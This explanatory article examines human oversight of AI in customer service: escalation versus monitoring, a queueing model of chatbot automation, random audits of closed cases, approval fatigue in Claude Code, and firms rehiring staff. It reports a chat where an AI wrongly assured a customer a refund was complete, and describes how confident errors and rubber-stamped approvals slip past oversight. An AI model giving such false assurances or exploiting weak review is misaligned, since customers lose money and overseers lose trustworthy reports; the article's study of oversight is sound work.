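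An example chat in the paper shows how a customer can bring an AI's confident error to a person's attention. The customer had paid 653 but was refunded only 598. The AI replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem. The customer kept asking where the money was, and the worker who took over found that a service fee was still owed to the customer. A customer who believed the AI's first answer would not have got the fee back.

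### Escalation or monitoring

Alibaba combined escalation with monitoring at the worker's discretion, which Wulf and colleagues treat as separate arrangements. In their example of monitoring, Salesforce's software shows supervisors live transcripts and signs of customers' mood, and lets them transfer any chat to a person.

Monitoring can catch errors that the software makes with confidence, because people can look at chats it has not flagged. But monitoring requires constant attention, and Wulf and colleagues warn that supervisors may trust a very reliable system too much, the same complacency that engineers found in simulators. Escalation requires little attention until a case arrives, then briefly requires intense work. Wulf and colleagues therefore consider it efficient for large numbers of standard requests with a few difficult exceptions. They recommend that a person approve every output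 for tasks where mistakes are dangerous.

These recommendations are not based on measured error rates. Escalation also saves attention by not showing people the cases the system is confident about, which include its confident errors. A shop that chooses escalation to reduce workload needs another way to find those errors.

### When the queue is full

A threshold helps only if someone has time for the cases below it. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) models a service in which one request of some type arrives in each time slot. For each request, a controller chooses how much to spend on a chatbot, from 0 to 1, and the chatbot's chance of success is proportional to that amount. Requests the chatbot fails to resolve join a queue for their type. One human agent serves one queue at a time and has a fixed chance of finishing a case in each slot. The aim is to minimise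 the chatbot's total cost plus a penalty for every case still unfinished at the end.

Even at full spending on the chatbot, the agent can keep up only if

Σ λ × (1 − p) / μ ≤ 1,

where, for each type of request, λ is its share of arrivals, p the chatbot's success rate at full spending and μ the agent's chance of finishing a case in one slot. With the figures that Montanari and colleagues use in their main simulation, the sum is 0.68, so the agent is busy about two-thirds of the time. Without the chatbot it would be 2.5, which means the service would need at least three such agents.

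The values of p and μ are unknown at first, so the controller estimates them from results, starting with optimistic estimates. For each type of request, it weights the queue by the penalty for leaving such cases unfinished and by the chatbot's estimated success rate. If the result reaches a cut-off, the controller uses the chatbot. Otherwise it sends the request straight to the human queue. Whether a customer gets a person therefore depends on both how busy the agent is and how good the chatbot is.

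The main conclusion is that an organisation cannot set automation and staff time separately, because staff must handle the requests that the chatbot fails to resolve. Montanari and colleagues prove that the extra cost of learning grows more slowly than the number of requests, so the extra cost per request shrinks towards zero. In simulations with invented data, their controller did better than three simpler policies.

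The agent in the model never tires, rushes or makes mistakes, and can switch between cases without losing time. Montanari and colleagues suggest extending the model to several agents with different skills and to more realistic service times. Another omission is more serious for oversight. In the model, any case the chatbot "resolves" leaves the system for good, so a chatbot that closed every case with a wrong answer would appear to perform perfectly.

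A manager could make the same mistake with a real queue by lowering the threshold from 85 to 60 percent. The wait would shorten immediately, but the additional errors would be in cases that nobody sees.

### Auditing finished cases

An organisation can estimate how many confident errors the software makes by checking a random sample of the cases it closed. Complaints and cases that employees handled cannot serve as the sample, because neither group is representative of the cases the software closed.

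Estimating how often rare errors occur requires a large sample. Wang and colleagues had assistants check software-generated ratings of 500 randomly chosen chats, more than they needed for a margin of error of five percentage points. That margin is adequate for an agreement rate near 85 percent. But if a shop audited 500 refunds and found five wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.3 percent. Finding 20 errors in 2,000 refunds would narrow the range to 0.6 to 1.5 percent.

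The shop can also use the results to decide whether to change the threshold. If most errors have scores just above the threshold, raising it will send many of them to employees. If the errors are spread evenly over all scores, raising it will mainly add to the queue. The shop can reopen the cases the auditors find to be wrong. Like any count of errors, an audit needs an agreed standard.

### Approving every action

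An organisation that does not trust the software's confidence can require a person to approve each action. But when requests for approval are frequent, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code is a programming assistant that can ask users for permission before it runs a command.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers do programming work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about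 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Those who reached 50 requests may also have clicked fastest from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline.

Anthropic used these results to promote an automatic check that replaces most of the requests. It blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The announcement does not report how many harmless commands the check or the testers stopped in this study, so the comparison does not show which was better at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. The check also escalates to people, because the program goes back to asking for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The 116 dangerous commands it let through were confident errors. The testers had refused only six of those, so equally attentive people reviewing the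 check's decisions would have caught few of its errors.

Users do examine some requests. They rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, though they may often have wanted a different approach rather than found an error. Mitchell and colleagues propose that AI agents complete a logical unit of work and present it for review as a whole. A shop, for example, could approve a customer's entire settlement once instead of approving the refund, the voucher and the letter separately.

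Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for signs that reviewers have stopped reading, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. If a reviewer misses planted errors, the employer could respond with a break, a change of task or retraining. They acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to do well on the measure without checking any better.

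### Customer service in 2026

Companies already use AI to settle customers' requests, but mostly alongside people. In an experiment at Alibaba, the company's system was suitable for less than 10 percent of chats, and Alibaba extended it to all workers the day after the experiment ended. Ingka, which runs most Ikea stores, has a chatbot that can handle about 47 percent of enquiries, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*. Ingka retrained many employees as interior design advisers instead of cutting around 8,500 jobs.

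Some firms have brought staff back. The payments company Klarna had said its AI assistant did as much work as about 700 employees. In 2025 it began recruiting human representatives again, and its chief executive said too much focus on costs had lowered the quality of service. Klarna still uses AI for routine enquiries and keeps people for more complicated ones, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*.

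Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs in July 2025, saying that a voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union replied that calls were increasing and staff were working overtime. In August, the bank reversed the cuts and admitted that its assessment had been wrong, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles*.

Surveys give a broader picture than these cases. *Customer service jobs lost to AI are coming back* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that only 20 percent of the 321 customer service leaders surveyed by the research firm Gartner in October 2025 had reduced the number of agents because of AI. Most had kept staff numbers steady while serving more customers. Gartner predicts that by 2027, half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI will rehire people for similar work. If both figures applied to the same organisations, only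 about one in ten would have cut jobs and then rehired.

In a survey of about 2,000 US hiring managers by the staffing firm Robert Half, 32 percent said they had eliminated a role because of AI and then rehired for it. The survey covered many kinds of work. One news report gives the 32 percent as a share of only those managers who had cut a job.

The companies' figures for enquiries handled and calls avoided are weak evidence of quality. An enquiry can count as handled because no person had to take over, so the count can include confident errors that customers did not report.
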